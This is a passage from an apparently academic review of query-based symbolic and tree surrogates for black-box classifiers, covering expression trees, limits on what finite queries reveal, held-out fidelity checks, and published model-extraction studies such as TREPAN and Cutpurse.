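Abroshan and colleagues support their objection that trained G-functions are rarely readable with an example. They ran Symbolic Pursuit on a known function, e^(−3x1 + x2) (with the inputs renumbered from 1), and got a single term:

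0.98·G([a weighted sum of x1 and x2]), with a = 0.24, −0.06 and b = 0.16, −0.47, 0.43

They could find no closed form for it because of its parameter values. This type of G-function has five parameters and reduces to an exponential times a power only if two pairs of gamma factors cancel. For that, 0.24 would have to equal 0.43, and −0.06 would have to equal 0.16 or −0.47. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters separately, and nothing forces any two to become exactly equal.

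Another reason the optimiser couldn't find the exact exponential with one term is that negative values are set to zero. The sum −3x1 + x2 is positive in one part of the unit square and negative in the rest, so a single term is constant in one of the two parts and can't match the exponential there.

Crabbe and colleagues largely concede the objection in their supplement. They note that many G-functions near the best one fit almost equally well, with no guarantee that they share its form. They propose penalizing differences between parameters that could cancel, which would push near-equal pairs to become equal with some loss of accuracy, but they report no results with this penalty. In the main paper, they admit that their surrogates often contain unfamiliar functions and argue that local expansions make up for this. Such expansions may satisfy a clinician who wants to know which inputs matter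 for one patient, but they don't provide the explicit risk equation promised in the 2019 paper.

### Trees of familiar functions

Abroshan and colleagues guarantee familiar functions by allowing no others. They use five, each with adjustable constants:

- a cubic polynomial, ax³ + bx² + cx + d
- an exponential, a·e^(−bx)
- a sine, a·sin(bx + c)
- a logarithm, a·log(bx + c)
- a fraction, ax/(bx² + cx + d)

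A tree arranges functions in two layers. Each middle node adds up functions of some of the inputs, then applies an outer function to that sum. The surrogate is the sum of the middle nodes' outputs. This is Kolmogorov's construction with fewer nodes and connections, and unlike the 2019 implementation, it keeps the outer functions. One middle node can therefore represent an interaction among any number of inputs. For example, x1x2x3 = exp(log x1 + log x2 + log x3) for positive inputs.

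Gradient descent can adjust the constants but can't turn a sine into a logarithm or remove a connection. A genetic search does that part:

1. Create 20 random trees, with a random function on each connection.
2. Improve the constants of every tree with a fixed number of gradient steps (20 in most of the tests).
3. Query the black box at random points and measure each tree's squared error, with an optional penalty for every connection.
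4. Keep the best few trees.
5. Refill the population with altered copies. Some copies take over a middle node from another surviving tree. Others get a new function on one connection or lose a connection.
6. Repeat for 10 to 30 generations, or until the error is small enough.

For e^(−3x1 + x2), the search returned

0.854·exp(−2.438·sin(1.371x1 − 0.0318) + 0.684x2/(0.016x2² + 0.204x2 + 0.426))

Anyone with school mathematics can evaluate this formula, which is a clear improvement on the G-function. Its R² is 0.996. Only the outer exponential matches the true function, although Abroshan and colleagues say that the search correctly identified the functional form. Inside the exponential, the formula has a sine in place of −3x1 and a fraction in place of x2. The cubic polynomial would have given both terms exactly.

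A reader who trusted the sine would draw false conclusions. Every increase of 0.1 in x1 cuts the true function's output by 26%, but it cuts the formula's output by 28% between 0 and 0.1 and by only 9% between 0.9 and 1. Beyond x1 = 1.17, the formula would start to rise. At (1, 1) it gives 0.23, while the true value is 0.14. These errors barely affect R² because the outputs there are small. Over a short range, part of a sine looks much like a straight line, and nothing in the search favors the line once the fit is good.

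### Comparisons between the methods

Abroshan and colleagues compared four methods on four known functions of two inputs. The table gives R².

| Function | Trees | Symbolic Pursuit | 2019 method | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x1 + x2) | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.273 | 0.658 |
| sin(x1x2) | 0.962 | 0.978 | −2.039 | 0.988 |
| x1x2/(x1² + x2) | 0.895 | 0.878 | −5.461 | 0.256 |
| sin(z)/z, where z = x1² + x2 | 0.952 | 0.937 | −0.263 | 0.886 |

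The trees do best on three of the four functions, though their lead over Symbolic Pursuit is small. (On the second function, their reported squared error of 0.012 would imply an R² of about 0.71, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

The 2019 method's scores seem to result from failed training. Its formula includes a function of the product x1x2, so the near-perfect fit to sin(x) reported in 2019 should have carried over to the second task. Its score on that task is far below 0.

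The genetic programming results come from gplearn, a software package from 2015. The 2025 edition of *SRBench*, cavalab's symbolic regression benchmark, covers 25 methods, so outperforming gplearn alone doesn't show that the trees outperform current symbolic regression methods.

With four to eight inputs, the trees kept an R² of at least 0.95 on exponentials and sines. Symbolic Pursuit was erratic. On an exponential of a weighted sum of four inputs, it scored −0.008 with the default random seed and 0.649 with another, and Abroshan and colleagues reported the higher score in their table. Symbolic Pursuit can represent that function exactly with a few terms, so its low scores come from the optimisation. On fractions, it scored higher than the trees at every input size.

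On trained models, neither method has a clear lead in fidelity. All figures are R² on held-out cases.

| Black box | Its own accuracy | Fidelity, trees | Fidelity, Symbolic Pursuit | Accuracy, trees | Accuracy, Symbolic Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, network | 0.703 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| Yacht, SVM | 0.781 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Energy, network | 0.924 | 0.970 | 0.996 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
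| Energy, SVM | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.908 | 0.914 |

Symbolic Pursuit is more faithful than the expression trees in three of the four cases. Abroshan and colleagues note that the trees are more accurate than the black boxes on the Yacht data and suggest that the black boxes overfit. For an auditor, however, the gain of 0.05 over the SVM is a sign that the trees imitate it imperfectly, as it was with PRiSM.

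Expression trees are much faster to fit than Symbolic Pursuit, which takes one to four seconds for each evaluation of a G-function. On the Yacht network, fitting on a personal computer took 45 minutes with trees and 215 minutes with Symbolic Pursuit. Formula length is harder to compare. A Symbolic Pursuit term can have a weight for every input, so one term of the wine surrogate has eleven weights besides the G-function's own parameters. A tree has a separate function for every connection, and Abroshan and colleagues print formulas only for invented functions of two or three inputs, so the length and readability of their formulas for Yacht and Energy are unknown.

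The only test of expression trees on classifiers repeats the feature-ranking experiment from 2019, with networks trained to predict labels. The trees were the best at ranking the relevant features on the exclusive-or dataset and were competitive on the other two. The test shows that the method runs on a classifier, but it doesn't measure how closely the formula follows the classifier's outputs.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

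Newer methods still mostly imitate regression models. In *Decomposable Neuro Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) query a trained model by varying one input while holding the others fixed, as RBF-HDMR does, but they repeat this with the other inputs fixed at many random values. A transformer pretrained on synthetic equations then proposes a formula with blank constants that fits all the resulting curves. For 5·log(x1)·(sin(x2²) + 1) − 4, the formula along x1 is c1·log(x1) + c2, whatever the value of x2. A genetic search merges the formulas for the separate inputs and fills in the constants.

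This removes the dependence on a single cut centre. In the three-input example, one x1 line in a hundred would have both x2 and x3 above 0.9 and so could reveal the penalty. Since the transformer is meant to find a pattern common to all the lines, it would probably still propose a straight line. Morales and Sheppard tested their method only on regression, and report that it consistently recovered the structure of the original equations, unlike the methods they compared it with.

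*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) tests symbolic surrogates on classifiers, but only locally. It implements SLIME, a variant of LIME that Fong and Motani proposed in 2025. SLIME gathers the real cases nearest to the case of interest, adds random points around it, queries the model and searches for a formula instead of a linear fit. On eight classification and regression datasets, Tan and colleagues compared both methods with a neural network's outputs at new points in the same neighbourhood, using predicted class probabilities for classification. SLIME was consistently closer than LIME, which is unsurprising because a flexible formula should fit better than a straight line. The comparison directly measures fidelity to a classifier, but only in the neighbourhoods of five cases per dataset.

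Some researchers fit a formula to a trained network without new queries. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a symbolic regression on a network's predictions for the same 196 items it was trained on. The researchers use the true outcomes only to score the finished formula. The regression does not constrain the formula to match the network between those items.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks offer another way to obtain formulas. Their connections are adjustable one-variable curves, which one can try to replace with familiar functions after training. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Approach for Automated Optimization of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) applies them to classification, and the trained network represented xy through (x + y)² and −(x − y)², the same identity that underlies Symbolic Pursuit's interactions. That network learned from data rather than by imitating another model. *From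 GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction* (2025) turns a trained network into formulas block by block, but the task is regression and the procedure requires the inputs and outputs of each internal block.

Language models have also begun to guide the search for equations. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, a language model proposes parts of an equation, and the algorithm keeps those that improve accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares several language models in this role with PySR, a widely used evolutionary program, on physical systems. Both papers fit equations to data about the world rather than imitate a trained classifier. Liu and Yang, by contrast, use a language model to write surrogates of clinical classifiers from queries alone.

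## What a surrogate misses when inputs are never queried

The query-based methods described so far all fit a formula to a finite list of inputs and outputs. For an input not on the list, the formula's output depends on which formulas the method allows and how it chooses among those that fit. A better optimiser can't fix this, because two different classifiers may give the same outputs for every input on the list.

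### Two classifiers with the same answers

Suppose a procedure queries a classifier f at n inputs and returns a surrogate g. Let h be a second classifier that gives the same answers as f at those n inputs but may differ elsewhere. The procedure then returns the same surrogate for h:

1. It chooses its first query before it has any answers, so the first query is the same for f and h.
2. Both classifiers give the same answer, so the second query is also the same. This reasoning applies to every later query.
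3. After n queries, the procedure has the same record for both classifiers, so it returns g in both cases.
4. At any input where f and h differ, g can match at most one of them.

If the scores of f and h differ by some amount at an input, the surrogate g must be wrong by at least half that amount for one of them. In the three-input example, let f be the classifier, with its penalty of 4 in the corner where all three inputs exceed 0.9, and let h be 4x1 − 2 everywhere. If no query falls in the corner, the surrogate's score there is wrong by at least 2 for either f or h. The two classifiers also give opposite labels in the corner, so the surrogate's label is wrong for one of them at every point there.

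The proof doesn't show that a hidden penalty is likely, and someone who returns 4x1 − 2 after 1,000 matching answers may well be right. But the answers fit the formula with the penalty equally well, so any reason to prefer the shorter formula has to come from something other than those answers.

### Adaptive queries

The second step of the proof already covers procedures that choose each query based on earlier answers. Randomizing the queries doesn't help either, because the argument holds for every sequence of random draws.

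Choosing queries adaptively does little to help rule out a penalty confined to a small region. If the cube is divided into 1,000 boxes with sides of 0.1, and a penalty could be in any one of them or in none, then ruling out all 1,000 possible penalties takes at least 1,000 queries. When the classifier is 4x1 − 2, with no penalty, 500 queries enter at most 500 boxes however the procedure places them, so at least 500 possible penalties would have produced the same answers. With ten inputs and a penalty box that spans a tenth of each one's range, the minimum rises to 10 billion queries.

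Adaptive querying becomes useful once a query has found the penalty. Starting from a point in the corner, ten bisection queries can locate one edge to within 0.001, so about 30 queries map the whole corner. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe adaptive designs that query where the surrogate is most uncertain or where the output seems to change in a complex way. These designs need some evidence of where to query. In the three-input example, every answer outside the corner lies exactly on a straight line, so those answers give no evidence of where the corner is.

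*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves a much stronger result for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. The number of queries needed to guarantee a small error at every input, for every network of a given size, grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers, even for adaptive and randomised procedures. For networks with 15 input variables, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error of about 0.001 would require more queries than atoms in the universe. Even if the allowed error is raised to 1, the paper's formula still gives about 10^115 queries.

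This theorem concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and a trained classifier may be much easier to copy. Achieving a small average error also takes far fewer queries than achieving a small maximum error. When Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function of one input, its maximum error was 0.19, almost 70 times its average error of 0.0028.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can learn certain networks to a small average error, even if it chooses its own queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a related theorem does not mean practical networks can't be learned.

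### Assumptions that replace queries

The builder can avoid the proof's conclusion only by ruling out h in advance. If the builder knows that the score is linear in three inputs, four well-placed queries determine it everywhere, because only a constant and three slopes are unknown. Berner and colleagues give the example of a polynomial in one input with degree below m, which m queries determine exactly. They note that similar results hold for polynomials with many inputs but few terms.

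Smoothness can also replace queries. If the builder knows that moving every input by at most t changes the score by at most 16t, then the gap between the score and the surrogate 4x1 − 2 changes by at most 20t, because the surrogate changes by at most 4t. The builder can then query the 27 points whose coordinates are each 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6. Every point in the cube is within 1/6 of one of these in each coordinate, so if the surrogate matches all 27 answers, its error is at most 20/6, or about 3.3, everywhere in the cube, which would rule out a drop of 4.

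In the three-input example, the surrogate matches all 27 answers because 5/6 is less than 0.9, but it is wrong by 4 in the corner. The score jumps at the corner's edge, so the smoothness assumption is false, and none of the 27 answers shows this.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, use a classical inequality that shows how smoothness links the average error to the worst error. For d inputs, it has the form

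worst error ≤ C · S^(d/(2α + d)) · E^(2α/(2α + d))

Here E is the root mean squared error over evenly spread inputs, α measures how many times one can differentiate the error, S bounds the size of the error and those derivatives, and C is a constant. With three inputs, the exponent on E is 2/3 when α is 3 and 2/5 when α is 1. The exponent approaches zero as α does, so when the error jumps, as it does at the corner's edge, a small average error does not limit the worst error. The exponent also falls as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and α equal to 1, halving this bound on the worst error requires reducing E 64-fold.

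Ding and colleagues study networks trained on noisy data, which is a harder problem than querying a classifier that gives exact answers. They prove that ReLU networks can achieve the best possible average error while their worst error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d + 1)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the worst error with ten inputs takes 2,048 times as much data. Networks with smoother units can do better if the target function is also smooth.

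Other designs save queries by assuming that interactions are small. Palar and colleagues describe screening designs that test dozens of inputs in very few runs by treating higher-order interactions as negligible. For three inputs, four runs at the ends of the ranges are enough to estimate a constant and three slopes. The two balanced choices of runs give very different results in the three-input example.

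| Inputs queried | Scores | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | −2, 2, 2, −2 | 4x1 − 2 |
| (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | −2, 2, −2, −2 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 2x3 |

Both formulas fit their four answers exactly. The first set of runs misses the corner. The second includes it, but its formula assumes no interactions, so the penalty appears as separate effects of x1, x2 and x3. This formula makes x2 and x3 look as important as x1, and over the whole cube it predicts the score less accurately than a constant would.

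### How many queries it takes to find the corner

The corner takes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the cube, so a uniform random query misses it with probability 0.999. A thousand queries all miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 2,995 queries, and the number of queries needed rises tenfold with each further condition in the rule.

| Inputs that must exceed 0.9 | Share of the input space | Chance that 1,000 queries all miss | Queries for a 95% chance of a hit |
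|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | about 300,000 |
| 10 | 10^−10 | practically 1 | about 3 × 10^10 |

At 1,000 queries a second, the queries in the last row would take 347 days. These figures depend on the number of conditions in the rule, not the number of inputs to the classifier. A query is as likely to satisfy a rule about three inputs in a classifier with 100 inputs as in one with three.

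Spreading the queries more evenly over each input's range helps very little. Latin hypercube sampling, which Palar and colleagues describe as a standard way to avoid gaps, divides each input's range into as many intervals as there are queries and places one query in each. With 1,000 queries, exactly 100 have x1 above 0.9, and the same is true of x2 and x3. But the method combines the three inputs' values at random, so the chance that no query has all three above 0.9 is still about 0.36.

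A single corner query may not be enough, either. Among 2,995 queries, it adds only about 0.005 to the mean squared error of 4x1 − 2, so a search that penalises long formulas could still select this short one.

Summary measures of fidelity also don't reveal the problem, since 4x1 − 2 still has an R² of 0.988 and predicts 99.9% of labels correctly.

### What a held-out check can certify

To estimate how often a surrogate and a classifier disagree, one can draw n fresh random inputs and compare the two labels for each. If the true disagreement rate is p, the labels agree on every input with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If no disagreements are found, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. If there is one disagreement, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

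In the three-input example, 4x1 − 2 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 uniform checks without a disagreement. The resulting upper limit of 0.3% on the disagreement rate would be correct, since the true rate is 0.1%, but the surrogate would still be wrong about every case in the corner. A low overall rate is weak evidence of accuracy within small groups, because a surrogate could satisfy the 0.3% limit and be wrong about every case in a group that makes up 0.3% of the total.

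The checks must also use inputs that the builder did not use to fit the surrogate or to choose among several surrogates. Otherwise, agreement is partly a result of the fitting or selection. A builder who finds a disagreement and repairs the formula therefore needs a new set of checks.

One can test scores in the same way by counting a disagreement whenever the surrogate's score differs from the classifier's by more than, say, 0.1. This limits how often large errors occur, but not how large they are, so a bound on the average error would also need a limit on the size of the rare errors.

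### When real cases differ from the queries

The 3/n limit holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the checks. Suppose 5% of a lender's real applicants fall in the corner, perhaps because the three inputs tend to be high together. The surrogate 4x1 − 2 would approve all of these applicants, whereas the classifier declines them, so its error rate would be 5%, 50 times its rate on uniform inputs.

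A builder who knows how the two distributions differ can adjust the limit. If real cases are at most k times as common as uniform queries in every region, the disagreement rate in use is at most k times the uniform rate. If k is 50, showing that fewer than 1% of applicants get a different label would take 15,000 uniform checks without a disagreement. But estimating k requires information about the applicants that query access doesn't provide.

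Checking real applicants takes far fewer queries. With 5% of them in the corner, 59 random applicants give a 95% chance of at least one disagreement, while uniform sampling needs 2,995 inputs for the same chance. About 300 applicants without a disagreement would be enough for the 1% limit. But this limit applies only while future applicants resemble those in the sample, and a new advertising campaign or a change in the economy could bring in a different group.

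A surrogate's fidelity can drop sharply on a different set of cases, as it did when Eshbaugh tested the linear surrogate of a house-price network on low-income areas. Some of that drop may come from the measure, which divides the squared error by the variance of the network's outputs. If the network's predictions vary less among low-income areas, the score falls even if the errors are no larger.

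In their survey of surrogates for simulations, Palar and colleagues state that explanations based on a surrogate are meaningful only within its domain of validity, where the surrogate is accurate and its data faithfully represent the original model. An engineer can often set this domain by fixing the range of each design variable, but a lender can't fix the range of its applicants in the same way.

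*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) makes a similar point about surrogates that imitate a classifier near a single case. The sampled neighbourhood determines where the surrogate does this, and therefore what its explanation means. A global formula also needs a description of the queries behind it, because a reader can interpret "4x1 − 2, fitted to 1,000 uniform queries, with no disagreement in 1,000 further ones" much more precisely than the formula alone.

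### Queries about cases that never occur

Uniform queries may also include many impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Suppose the inputs of every real case lie within 0.1 of one another. A uniform query meets this condition 19% of the time with two inputs, 2.8% with three, and about once in 110 million queries with ten.

These queries waste time, and they also make a surrogate less accurate on real cases if it is too simple to fit everywhere, because fitting it to them reduces errors on impossible cases at the expense of real ones. For example, suppose a score is x1x2, the surrogate must be linear, and real cases always have x1 equal to x2, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best fit to uniform queries is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25, which has a mean squared error of 0.0125 on real cases. Changing the constant to −1/6 reduces this error to 0.0056.

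Palar and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that explain a prediction by altering its inputs, because the altered designs may violate physical constraints. When such a method looks for the smallest input change that would change the prediction, they advise searching only feasible designs.

But impossible cases can provide information that real ones don't. In the example above, x1 − 1/6 fits the real cases exactly as well as 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 1/6, so an auditor who queries only real cases can't tell whether the classifier uses x1, x2 or both. If x2 were a protected characteristic, such as age or sex, whether the classifier uses it could matter more than a small improvement in fit. A few queries with x1 and x2 far apart would show which inputs it uses.

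### Surrogates as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many parts of the brain without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI systems can produce similar illusions. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activations of BERT, a language model. These classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than the same kind of classifier applied to copies of BERT with random weights.

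The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate estimated from a finite number of queries. To define the task, a researcher has to specify the query distribution, the set of allowed explanations, and the measure of error. For the 2019 symbolic metamodels, these are uniform inputs, formulas in the chosen class, and squared error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest expected error over the query distribution, and a method can only estimate it from the queries it makes.

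The paper also distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. All of them can occur in the three-input example.

| Failure | How it can occur in the three-input example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The query distribution covers the whole cube, but all 1,000 queries happen to miss the corner |
| Misspecification | The method allows only terms in one or two inputs, so no allowed formula fits the corner |
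| Non-identifiability | The query distribution never includes the corner, so formulas with and without the penalty fit equally well |
| Mismatch between estimate and claim | The builder measures fidelity on uniform inputs, but presents it as fidelity for real applicants |

More queries from the same distribution reduce only estimation error. Addressing misspecification requires a richer set of formulas, and addressing the last two failures requires different queries or a narrower claim. Removing awkward queries doesn't resolve non-identifiability either. The paper points out that when some allowed explanation fits every query exactly, removing queries either leaves the set of exact fits unchanged or enlarges it.

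*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the uncertainty of an explanation and lists bootstrapping as one way to do so. A bootstrap draws new samples from the queries already made and refits the surrogate to each. This can reveal unstable coefficients, but it can't reveal errors in a region that no query has reached. If all 1,000 original queries miss the corner, every new sample misses it too, and a method that prefers short formulas returns 4x1 − 2 each time. The bootstrap would then show no uncertainty, while by the 3/n rule, 1,000 fresh checks without a disagreement would still be consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 0.3%.

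Even a complete record of inputs and outputs may not reveal how a model works internally. The paper gives the example of a system with one input, either 0 or 1, and two internal units that both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one unit is 1. An explanation that uses either unit alone reproduces every output. To show that the output depends on both, someone would have to set a unit to 1 while the input is 0, which requires access to the system's internals.

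## How the placing of queries and the detail of answers change what is recovered

A builder who already knows what kind of model a classifier uses can recover it exactly with a few well-placed queries. The number needed depends on where the queries are placed and how much detail the classifier returns for each one.

### Linear models

A linear score in d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and each query that returns a score or a probability gives one equation in them, so d + 1 queries are enough if the inputs vary independently. If x2 has the same value in every query, for example, the builder can't separate its coefficient from the constant.

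In the three-input example, the simplest choice is the origin and the three unit points.

| x1, x2, x3 | Score | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −2 | The constant is −2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | The coefficient of x1 is 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −2 | The coefficient of x2 is 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −2 | The coefficient of x3 is 0 |

The result, 4x1 − 2, is exact everywhere except in the corner where all three inputs exceed 0.9. Four queries placed inside that corner would give 4x1 − 6, which is exact there but wrong everywhere else, and which declines every applicant. Each formula fits its own four answers perfectly. A fifth query can test whether the classifier is linear, but only at the point where the builder places it. A query at (1, 1, 1) would expose the first formula's error, while a random query would have a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

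Rounding does little harm here. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the same four queries give 3.98x1 − 1.99. With one decimal they give 4.39x1 − 2.20, and the boundary is still at 0.5.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried equation solving on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they copied a logistic regression for handwritten digits with 650 queries and one for census data with 1,485. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. Equation solving doesn't work for decision trees, which return one fixed confidence value for each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues instead used these values to label the leaves, and recovered a credit-scoring tree on BigML with 1,150 queries.

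### Boundaries from labels alone

Suppose the service returns only "approve" or "decline". With x2 and x3 held at 0.5, the classifier in the three-input example declines at x1 = 0 and approves at x1 = 1, so the decision changes somewhere in between. The builder can query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries place the boundary between 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/1024. The slope stays unknown however many labels the builder collects.

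A builder who assumes that the boundary is flat can tell from three points on it that x2 and x3 have no effect. That takes about 30 labels, compared with four scores. The gap can be much wider for other models. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

Bisection must start from two inputs with different labels. With x2 and x3 at 0.95, the classifier declines at x1 = 0, approves between 0.5 and 0.9, and declines again at x1 = 1. A builder who checked only the two ends would see "decline" twice and might conclude that x1 makes no difference there.

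### Trees grown with new queries

When the builder doesn't want to assume a linear form, a decision tree is an old alternative. A tree learned from a fixed dataset runs short of data as it grows, because each new condition divides the remaining cases. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that someone who can query the model doesn't have this problem. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs wherever the tree needs them:

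1. Label every training case with the network's answer.
2. Pick the unfinished node with the most to gain, which is the share of cases that reach it times the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
3. If fewer than 1,000 cases are available there, generate inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node, and query the network.
4. Choose the condition that best separates the classes. It can be a rule such as "at least two of these three".
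5. Turn a new node into a leaf if queries show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class.
6. Stop when the tree has 15 conditions or no unfinished nodes.

Craven and Shavlik used these thresholds in their experiments. They extracted trees from small networks on four datasets and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

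| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets and had fewer conditions, about 9 to 12 on average. They were less impressive as copies of the networks. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on one test case in seven, though its accuracy was only three points lower. Since there were only two classes, the tree was right in about 40% of these disagreements.

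TREPAN's stopping rule would also make the tree miss the corner in the three-input example. After the tree splits at x1 = 0.5, the classifier approves 99.8% of evenly spread inputs above the split. This is well over the 95% threshold, so the node becomes a leaf even if some queries land in the corner and return "decline".

The generated inputs may also differ from real cases, because TREPAN draws each feature separately and ignores correlations. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants fall in the corner where all three features exceed 0.9, and the rest are spread evenly over the cube. Then 14.5% of applicants exceed 0.9 on any given feature. Drawing the three features separately produces an input in the corner only 0.3% of the time.

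Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, deal with part of this problem by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from it, so features that are high in the same cluster can be high together in the new inputs. At each step in growing a tree, the algorithm samples inputs that reach a leaf, queries the model on them, and splits the leaf whose best condition separates the classes most. On six classification tasks, the trees' fidelity (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall) was between 0.842 and 0.997. CART, a standard tree algorithm that makes no new queries, scored lower on every task, between 0.818 and 0.967.

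More queries also made the extracted trees more stable, but two extractions from the same model could still give different rules. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding nodes were identical with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% with 20,000.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. That ideal tree need not agree with the black box. If a classifier approves when exactly one of two evenly spread inputs exceeds 0.5, no single condition separates the classes at all, so the procedure stops immediately and is right half the time. (The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but the example shows why the ideal tree is a weaker target than the classifier.)

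The three-input example is easier for this method. With uniform queries and unlimited data, the ideal tree reproduces every label with four conditions. With limited data, the first split makes the queries more likely to hit the corner. A sample of 1,000 queries misses it entirely 37% of the time when drawn from the whole cube, but 14% of the time when restricted to x1 above 0.5. If every query misses, every answer is "approve" and the algorithm stops.

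*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes TREPAC, a later method with a bound on the tree's error relative to the classifier for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries. With uniform queries and an allowed error of 1%, a tree that only checks whether x1 exceeds 0.5 would satisfy the bound.

### Answers that contain a counterfactual

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, a nearby input that receives a different label. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies how much these counterfactuals reveal about tree-based models when the caller can restrict the search for them to a chosen box of inputs.

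In the three-input example, fewer than ten counterfactual answers settle every label in the cube. The first counterfactual for the centre of the cube shows the boundary at x1 = 0.5. The builder then asks about the box where x1 is above 0.5. Its centre is approved, and the only declined inputs in the box are in the corner, so the service has to return a point there. Few answers are needed because a reply of "no counterfactual in this box" gives the label of every input in the box, while an ordinary answer gives the label of a single point.

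A service that returns counterfactuals restricted to a box does the searching that the surrogate's builder would otherwise have to do. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, note that deployed services rarely offer such counterfactuals. Even with them, some trees take many queries to recover. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* shows that this kind of search needs at least one query per square when the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

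### Whether explanations help to choose queries

Magara and colleagues examine two more common kinds of explanation, LIME and SHAP, which an earlier extraction method, Autolycus, uses to choose its next queries. Both rank the inputs by their influence on a prediction, and Autolycus changes the inputs at the top of the ranking. LIME also divides each numeric input into ranges, and Autolycus uses the edges of those ranges as the next values to try. Magara and colleagues wanted to know which helps, the ranking or the range edges, and whether it reveals anything about the classifier.

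The experiments covered five types of classifier on six datasets and measured fidelity, which is how often a copy gave the same label as the original on held-out cases. Replacing the ranking with a random choice of inputs made no detectable difference on average. Relative to random choice, the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points and the LIME ranking by −0.64, and both confidence intervals include zero. Using the range edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points for a logistic regression that recommends crops.

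But LIME by default places the bin edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they don't depend on the classifier, and anyone with similar data can compute them. Magara and colleagues did this in the 12 cases where edges had clearly helped, and the edges they computed worked as well as the service's own. For the crop model, one example of each crop was enough. The service's edges were better, by about 5 points, only when the copier had examples from fewer than half of the classes.

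Their own method, Cutpurse, does not use explanations. It generates varied inputs to cover more of the input space, bisects between inputs with different labels, and then tries values just beyond the edges it has constructed itself. The table gives fidelity in percent for a budget of 1,000 queries. The average also includes a breast cancer dataset with a budget of 100 queries.

| Classifier | No explanations or edges | Service's ranking | Service's ranking and edges (Autolycus) | Home-made edges | Cutpurse |
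|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | 38.9 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Handwritten digits, random forest | 47.6 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 73.4 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 81.6 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
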